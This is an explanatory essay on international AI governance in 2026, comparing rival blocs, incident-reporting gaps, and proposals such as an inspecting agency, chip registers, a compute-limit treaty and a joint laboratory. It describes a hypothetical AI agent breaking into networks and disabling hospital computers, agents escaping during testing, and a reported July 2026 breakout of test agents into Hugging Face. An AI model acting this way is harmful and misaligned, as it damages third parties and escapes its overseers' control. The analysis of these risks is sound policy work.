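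At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but added that "we have to be careful". China's ambassador in Washington had invited the United States to join WAICO shortly beforehand, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Although the two governments were willing to talk about accidents, they were competing over hardware. China opposed new rules that the US Commerce Department had issued on 16 November to restrict remote access to some advanced chips and servers.

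### Where an incident report would go

Suppose an American company sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to customers in Europe. While doing a routine job, the agent breaks into other organizations' networks and disables hospital computers in Germany and Brazil. No single international body would receive a report and investigate the whole incident.

| Body | Would it receive a report? | What could it do? |
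|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Yes, if the agent runs on one of the models under the strictest rules | Demand information, test the model, and restrict or recall it in the EU |
| OECD | Not necessarily; its monitor relies largely on news reports | Record the incident and compare it with others |
| G7 | No, but its code asks companies to share information | Nothing directly |
| Network of safety institutes | Only if the company or a member government chose to tell it | Help to reproduce the failure, if the company gave access |
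| UN panel and Dialogue | No | Discuss the incident in a later report or session |
| WAICO | Perhaps from Brazil, which has signed its agreement | Discuss it, but the United States is not a member |
| Pax Silica | Perhaps, through its proposed group on security | Share advice among members |
| US–China channel | Only if one government decided to use it | Explain that the intrusion was an accident |

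The EU has the clearest procedure for reporting incidents. The AI Act requires developers to report them without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice that supports the Act sets deadlines. A company that follows the code sends a first report within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Most large American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

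The AI Office could then order changes to the model and, if those changes were not enough, take it off the European market. It could not help the Brazilian hospital or stop the company from selling the agent elsewhere. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, which limits what they can share with Brazil.

The company might also have to report at home. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, large developers must tell the state's emergency office about certain critical incidents within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly, so the company's lawyers would first have to decide whether a few disabled hospitals qualified.

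German officials could therefore learn the details through Brussels within days, while Brazilian officials might have to rely on voluntary disclosure by the company or on news reports. After a nuclear accident, the post-Chernobyl convention requires governments to notify other countries at risk. No AI agreement places a similar duty on the United States, or on China if the developer were Chinese.

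The case is harder if the agent escapes during a test before release. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the company could argue that it owed the AI Office no report, even though the hospitals suffered the same damage.

The US–China channel would be most useful if the agent had entered a Chinese network. Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the officials would have to believe the explanation, and the two governments have published no procedure for sharing evidence.

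### Conflict, coordination and gaps

Cihon and colleagues wanted someone to monitor AI governance for conflict, coordination and gaps. By late 2026 there was enough governance to monitor, but the rules were too new to have much of a track record.

Direct conflicts between the rules are fairly rare, mainly because so few are binding. WAICO's members want AI to be beneficial, safe and fair, and a G7 government could say the same. The clearest conflict is over membership, since the American letter would make countries choose between WAICO and Pax Silica. But Sytnik observes that the letter was a draft political demand, not a procedure for expelling anyone, and that Kazakhstan has not broken the terms of either body.

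Conflicts become more likely as governments begin to enforce national laws. For example, a 2021 Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official permission. If the European Commission demanded records about a Chinese model after an accident, the developer might have to break either Chinese or EU law.

The Western bodies coordinate fairly well. The OECD handles the company reports for the G7, the EU takes part in nearly all of these bodies, and many of the same officials meet repeatedly. This resembles the deference Pratt found elsewhere.

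Links with WAICO, China's organization, are much weaker. Its founders say it will follow the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But nobody has agreed how its work on standards should relate to the OECD's or the EU's. Even the BRICS countries are divided over WAICO. Seven of the 11 members Sytnik counts have signed its agreement, while India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. BRICS leaders welcomed China's annual AI conference in their Delhi declaration in September but did not mention WAICO.

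The regime complex does worst at filling gaps. The UN bodies, WAICO, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention all leave out military AI or national defence. The negotiations on autonomous weapons cover only part of military AI, which leaves a great deal to private talks between presidents. None of the international bodies can inspect a developer's laboratory without the host government's consent, or order every developer to stop a dangerous kind of training. A Finnish-led call for a new institution shows that some governments have noticed these gaps, but nobody has founded one yet.

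Cihon and colleagues hoped that several institutions might find and fill such gaps on their own. There are a few signs of this, such as the incident channel, which gives the United States and China a way to talk that the UN did not provide. But governments have mostly added bodies for discussion and industrial policy, where they already wanted to cooperate. They have avoided tasks that would restrict their own armies or leading companies.

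### Rivals for members, with different work

AI governance does not fit neatly into one of Biermann and colleagues' three kinds of fragmentation. It is not synergistic, because it has no core institution. The Western bodies are cooperative, with loose ties and compatible aims. The UN bodies are also cooperative, but less securely, because the United States, a member of the General Assembly, voted against the panel's membership.

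WAICO and Pax Silica are closer to conflictive fragmentation, because the two leading AI powers support different groups and one power wants countries to choose between them. But the groups' basic principles don't contradict each other as openly as the seed treaties' rules on ownership did. The complex as a whole is probably best described as cooperative on safety, where the rules are weak, and increasingly conflictive on who gets chips, minerals and models.

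The two groups mostly do different work. Pax Silica tries to secure supplies and keep sensitive technology from rivals, while WAICO offers training and access to AI, mainly to developing countries. A government could in principle export minerals through Pax Silica and train its officials through WAICO. Kazakhstan presumably hoped to do this, and having both options should improve its bargaining position with each group.

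But they compete for members, and through them for resources and customers. A country that joins American export controls may have to restrict what it sells to China. American officials may trust a country less with advanced chips if it builds its public services on Chinese models. Some governments have become careful. Singapore, for example, belongs to Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco declaration, but was still considering an invitation to WAICO when Sytnik wrote.

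The rivalry between WAICO and Pax Silica matters for preventing a catastrophe mainly because it could make future limits on dangerous AI harder to agree on, if governments come to see every proposal as American or Chinese. Neither group limits the development of dangerous AI now, so their rivalry does not weaken an existing limit. Strict export controls might help to slow a dangerous project in a rival country, but they also give that country another reason to build its own chips and leave other governments knowing less about its work.

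### Signs of convergence

A more optimistic reading gives less weight to the diplomatic blocs and more to scientists and engineers, who may be building shared knowledge that any institution could later use. The OECD, for instance, defines an AI system as a machine that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention use nearly the same definition, so lawyers working under either one at least start with a similar idea of what an AI system is.

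Countries have also cooperated on scientific assessments despite their political divisions. About a hundred experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the first *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Governments, including China's, nominated experts to advise on the reports. The new UN panel gives this kind of work a permanent place in an organization open to all states, though it duplicates some of what the reports already do.

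Members of the safety institutes' network have run several joint tests, including one in 2025 on AI agents. In that test, they checked whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyberattacks, and compared results across languages. These exercises help testers agree on methods, so that testers in London can interpret a result from Singapore. American and Chinese experts also work together on a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In 2023, the two organizations published a standard for how organizations should manage AI.

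This convergence is limited. The ISO standard covers how a company organizes its risk management but doesn't specify which models are too dangerous to build. Europe is writing separate technical standards to support its AI Act, and WAICO's members also want a role in standards. The United States backed the first safety report but not the second, and then opposed the UN panel. Shared science is therefore vulnerable to the same political disputes as the institutions, even if researchers keep cooperating.

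Agreement on the evidence also does not produce agreement on what to do. Climate scientists have jointly assessed global warming since 1988, but emissions kept rising for decades. The ozone assessments had more effect partly because the Montreal Protocol's members could act on them by majority vote. If the UN's panel warned that a particular kind of AI agent was dangerous, the Global Dialogue could discuss the warning, but each government would decide for itself whether to restrict the developers on its territory.

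## Proposals for a central AI institution and the alternatives

Some people don't want to leave such decisions to each government, and researchers, companies and politicians have proposed dozens of new institutions for AI. A central institution could set the rules for AI, check whether anyone breaks them, or build advanced AI itself, and people who call for one often don't make clear which they mean.

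### Rules, verification and development

Governments have centralized standard-setting, inspection and research separately in other fields. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes common safety standards for air travel, but national authorities license the pilots and inspect the aircraft. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, while the promise not to build weapons comes from a separate treaty. Members of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. CERN does not make rules for other laboratories or inspect them.

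A government may want one of these and fear another. It might accept common safety tests but refuse to let foreign inspectors see how its companies build their models. Combining them can also create a conflict of interest, since an organization that built advanced AI would be a poor judge of whether that AI was safe.

Many proposals combine several functions in one institution. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would inspect AI systems, test them against safety standards and restrict how widely companies could deploy them. The power to restrict deployment would exceed the IAEA's powers, since the agency can't order a government to close a reactor.

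### Seven models

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models by what the institution would do. Maas had earlier written about centralization with Cihon and Kemp.

| Model | Familiar example | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | An observatory with a database of incidents and a registry of important systems |
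| Political consensus and norms | G7, G20, OECD | A forum in a neutral country that starts with non-binding rules |
| Coordination of policy | WTO, ICAO | Certification of countries that regulate AI well enough |
| Enforcement of restrictions | IAEA | Inspections of data centres, or a ban on the largest training runs |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | A board that watches for AI crises and coordinates the response |
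| Joint research | CERN | One laboratory that several governments own |
| Distribution of benefits | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | Access to advanced models for countries that can't build them |

Existing bodies already do some of the less demanding work, such as scientific assessment and training, but none enforces global limits or runs a joint frontier laboratory. Proposals for enforcement are especially common, and many cite the IAEA.

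Maas and Villalobos warn that people who draw on organizations founded decades ago may underestimate how much diplomacy has changed. Governments now tend to extend existing rules and institutions, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. They also report Huw Roberts's objection that even the mildest model, the IPCC, may be premature for AI, because almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC.

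### An agency that inspects

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed one version of an IAEA for AI. The agency's short list of prohibitions would chiefly cover autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and systems that pose a real risk of escaping control. It would also write safety standards, warn governments of emergencies and develop the forensic skill to trace a rogue system to its maker. A board of governments would supervise it year-round, as at the IAEA.

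Chesterman's agency would need a way to find secret projects. Yonadav Shavit suggested one in 2023, based on the specialised chips developers use by the thousand to train a large model. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would choose chips, read the saved copies and check that they matched the records. They would also track chip sales to check whether a country had undeclared chips.

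Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden project. If inspectors check 300 declared chips at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. But if the country never declared those 10,000 chips, inspectors could check every declared chip and find none of them. A complete register of chips therefore matters more than a large number of inspections.

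A central AI agency would need every country with large data centres to join, above all the United States and China, and it is doubtful that they would. If they secured an exemption like that of the five recognized nuclear powers, the agency could not inspect the laboratories it most needed to see. Inspectors would also come close to trained models, which are easier to steal than a reactor because they are files. The United States rejected inspections of biological laboratories in 2001 partly to protect commercial secrets, and AI companies have at least as much to lose.

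### Certifying whole countries

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would get around the problem of secrets by certifying countries instead of companies. National regulators would inspect the developers, and the organization would judge whether each country's regulation of civilian AI met an agreed standard. Governments could ban imports of any product whose supply chain used AI from an uncertified country, and stop selling chips to that country. According to Maas and Villalobos, the organization could also do the monitoring for governments that had not yet built up the capacity to do it themselves.

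The proposal borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which evaluates how well countries fight money laundering. The task force has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of customers in countries on its public lists. Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing. This is good evidence that market access can change a country's laws, though passing a law is easier than enforcing it.

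Trager's organization would have trouble detecting cheating if a regulator helped its own country's companies hide it. Auditors could compare the regulator's reports with chip sales or the testimony of former employees, but they would seldom inspect a developer directly. Imports would also be hard to police. A bank can see which country a payment comes from, but a customs officer can't tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a washing machine.

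The organization would not need every country at the start, only enough large markets to make exclusion expensive. The plan depends on members' willingness to exclude a large economy, and the Financial Action Task Force's record on this is discouraging. In 2025 its blacklist contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. It had suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but had never put Russia on its blacklist or grey list. Governments that depended on American software and Chinese goods would have even more reason to find that both countries met the standard.

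### A treaty to halt the most dangerous development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, believes that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. In 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence too soon, while letting people keep using today's AI.

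The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model is among the most capable. Runs above 10²² would need monitoring. Anyone with a chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were introduced in 2022, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Members would track chips from the factory onwards, check how their owners used them, and rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find hidden projects.

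The speed of AI chips shows why the draft counts such small clusters. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that when training a model.

| H100 chips in a hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years |
| 100 | About 10 months |
| 1,000 | About 4 weeks |
| 10,000 | About 3 days |

Someone with 16 hidden chips could do little before the members had time to notice, but a thousand would be enough to break the limit within a month.

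The limit would also weaken as training methods improved. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and their co-authors estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for 40 months, a training run of 10²⁴ calculations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ today. The draft would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

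The ban on research into better training methods is the least plausible part of the treaty. Inspectors can count chips, but a few researchers can develop a better method on ordinary computers, and detecting them would require monitoring scientists as well as data centres. MIRI's team concedes that technical advances could make the agreement less effective and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. The treaty is also a weakest-link problem, because the United States and China would have to join first, followed in time by every country able to host a thousand chips.

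### A joint laboratory

The most centralized proposals would have advanced AI built in only one place. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would halt all such work elsewhere and share the benefits of the laboratory's discoveries. Less capable, specialized AI would remain open to everyone.

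The consortium couldn't find competing laboratories on its own, so it would need something like Chesterman's inspectors or MIRI's register of chips to enforce its monopoly. The proposal doesn't address whether a moratorium is politically feasible. Every country with a leading developer would have to take part and hand its most valuable technology to an organization it shared with its rivals. CERN's members never had to do that, because particle physics has little immediate commercial or military use. A monopoly would also be a single point of failure if thieves copied its models or one government took control of it.

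A more modest plan would only create a joint laboratory. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a blueprint by Yoshua Bengio and researchers from seven institutions, which calls for countries to pool computing power, data and talent. The researchers proposed this because they see the concentration of AI in very few hands as a threat to other countries' sovereignty, economies and security. Such a laboratory could begin with a handful of willing governments and would not require verification. But it would not restrain existing developers, and it might give them another competitor to race against.

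### What twenty countries asked for

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the opening of the UN General Assembly. Its 22 signatories were the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Some news reports mistakenly counted 22 countries. By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

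The original signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, which had already joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, also signed. The United States, China, India, Britain and France did not.

The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deploying a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and bring governments together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would centralize rules and perhaps verification, but not development. "Enable verification" could describe either an agency with its own inspectors or an organization like Trager's that only certifies national regulators.

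The statement creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Its sponsors disagreed about where the work should happen. Stubb told Politico that he would personally like a body similar to the IAEA within the UN, but he left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Støre made the same comparison with the IAEA but wanted the G7 and G20 to take a larger part because they are more focused, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

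Stubb hoped to bring in the United States and China. The day after the statement appeared, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Later steps have been smaller. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and online. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes him saying that all of them made commitments on independent evaluation, sharing alerts after serious incidents, and the responsibility of developers.

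The French presidency published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), they promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut down their models, but the presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA, which had helped write the blueprint for a joint laboratory, complained that the call lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026)).

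Three days later Britain and Norway agreed to exchange methods for testing AI and to make international governance more "interoperable". Their *Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) creates no legal obligations and does not mention a new institution. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to make AI a priority, so Støre's preference for smaller forums may be easier to act on than Stubb's preference for the UN.

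Some critics don't want to wait for either. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that Europe and the United States could already hold developers liable by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) wants every country to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from its market.

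National laws like these could take effect much sooner than a treaty. They would also give a later international body something to coordinate, since Trager's certificates would be worthless without national regulators. But these laws bind a developer only where it is based or wants customers. A reckless developer in a country without such a law could still endanger everyone else.

### The case for several linked bodies

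In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) think the search for one institution is a mistake. They divide the work into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits, and protecting collective security. Each would probably need several institutions with different members. A scientific body or a programme to share benefits gains from including nearly everyone, but on other matters a group of countries with similar aims and real technical ability may agree sooner. Companies and campaign groups could have seats in some of these bodies but not others.

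Klein and Patrick also give a practical reason for a regime complex. Governments can start one with non-binding declarations and norms, then write these into the work of formal organizations as agreement grows. A treaty would take too long for many AI issues and might never come. Klein and Patrick expect governments mostly to adapt existing institutions and to create new ones only for some functions.

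They also acknowledge the usual drawbacks of a regime complex, such as gaps and contradictory rules, and think the United States and China are especially likely to back rival organizations. They point to cyberspace, where discord among the major powers led to extreme fragmentation. They recommend that governments agree on shared principles early and include a wide range of countries, as Britain did when it invited China to its 2023 AI summit.

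By late 2026, much of this had happened, including the rivalry, which emerged between WAICO and Pax Silica. Collective security had advanced least of the four functions. Klein and Patrick were right about what governments would create, but that does not show that it would be enough.

Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi make a similar recommendation in *Global AI governance* (2024). They identify two sets of obstacles to cooperation. Governments see AI as central to their competition with one another, and the international institutions they would have to work through are dysfunctional. A new central body would face both. They therefore recommend strengthening the existing, weak regime complex by improving coordination between institutions and giving each more staff and expertise, in the hope that progress in one institution would encourage progress in others.

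This would help with the failure that struck hospitals in Germany and Brazil in the earlier example. The European Commission could agree to pass a summary of the company's report to the OECD, which could alert Brazil and any other country at risk. That would require an agreement on trade secrets and a few more staff, but no new treaty. It wouldn't let anyone into the company's laboratory, though, and the rivalry that hinders a central inspector would also limit how much information American and Chinese institutions shared with each other.

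A coordinating body could be a compromise between one central institution and many separate ones. Luke Kemp and others, in a proposal that Maas and Villalobos include in their review, called for a body to coordinate existing efforts and encourage new treaties on neglected subjects. It would have less power than an inspectorate, but it would at least be responsible for identifying tasks that nobody had taken on.

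Maas's book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, focuses on how well institutions cope with change rather than how many there are. He describes three kinds of change that happen together: AI systems acquire new uses, AI alters how international law operates, and the politics among institutions shifts. He argues that many approaches will prove too static. For example, a threshold of 10²⁴ calculations would need regular revision to keep the same meaning. His argument applies to both sides of the debate, since either a central agency or a regime complex can get stuck with obsolete rules, though a regime complex may have more of them.

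### Few chip suppliers

Controlling AI through chips is plausible because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC earned about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, and it dominates production of the most advanced chips. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that chips designed by Nvidia provided about 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

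An agency could therefore start a register of new chips with the cooperation of a few companies and the governments that regulate them. In this respect AI is easier to control than biotechnology, where a laboratory can grow its own dangerous material. Of the governments that regulate those companies, the Netherlands signed the Finnish-led statement, but the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not.

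The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI put the world's total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, and that total has since grown. The thousand chips that could break MIRI's limit in a month would be less than one in 15,000 of these. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. They did so despite American export controls, but there was no global register, which would have made the chips easier to trace.

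Concentrated supply also gives only limited support to the case for a universal institution, because the few governments that regulate the suppliers could control sales as a club, and to some extent already do. But they could not, as a club, verify their own compliance with limits. Huawei already designs AI chips for Chinese factories that lack ASML's best machines. If those factories catch up, a register that China has not joined will cover less of the world's computing power every year, which is a reason to bring China in while the foreign suppliers still matter.

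### Open-weight models

A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. Even with a register of chips, no one can recall the copies. When Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025, it reported more than 300 million downloads of its open-weight models and more than 100,000 models that others had made from them.

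DeepSeek, another Chinese company, showed how capable such a model could be. It published V3 in December 2024 and reported training it in less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia chips, a version weakened to comply with American rules. A standard estimate of the computation used in training assumes six calculations per active parameter for each piece of text. With 37 billion parameters active at a time and 14.8 trillion pieces of text, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is already more than three times MIRI's proposed limit, and people around the world have copies of the model.

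Closed models have usually been ahead of open-weight ones, but not by long. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. With a lag that short, a central agency that found a dangerous ability in a closed model might have only months before someone published an open-weight model with the same ability.

The four proposals would handle open models differently. Inspectors could examine a model before its developer published it, but they could not inspect its millions of users afterwards. An import ban would do little to stop people from downloading a model for free. MIRI's treaty could stop developers from training more powerful open models, but it could not stop people from using those already in circulation. A joint laboratory would keep its weights secret, though a single theft could expose them.

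Once a model is public, protection depends mostly on defences at the places where someone might use it to do harm, and these places have little in common. DNA suppliers can refuse a dangerous order whether or not an AI helped to design it. Hospitals and power companies can repair weak points in their networks, and police can pursue the people responsible. Separate institutions already do this work, so Klein and Patrick's division of labour suits this problem better than a central agency does.

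Before a model's weights are published, the opposite is true. A rule against releasing the weights of the most dangerous models fails if one capable developer works in a country that ignores it, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The rule could be short, and each government could enforce it at home. But American and Chinese officials are unlikely to take each other's word, so each side would need a way to confirm that the other was testing its models before release.
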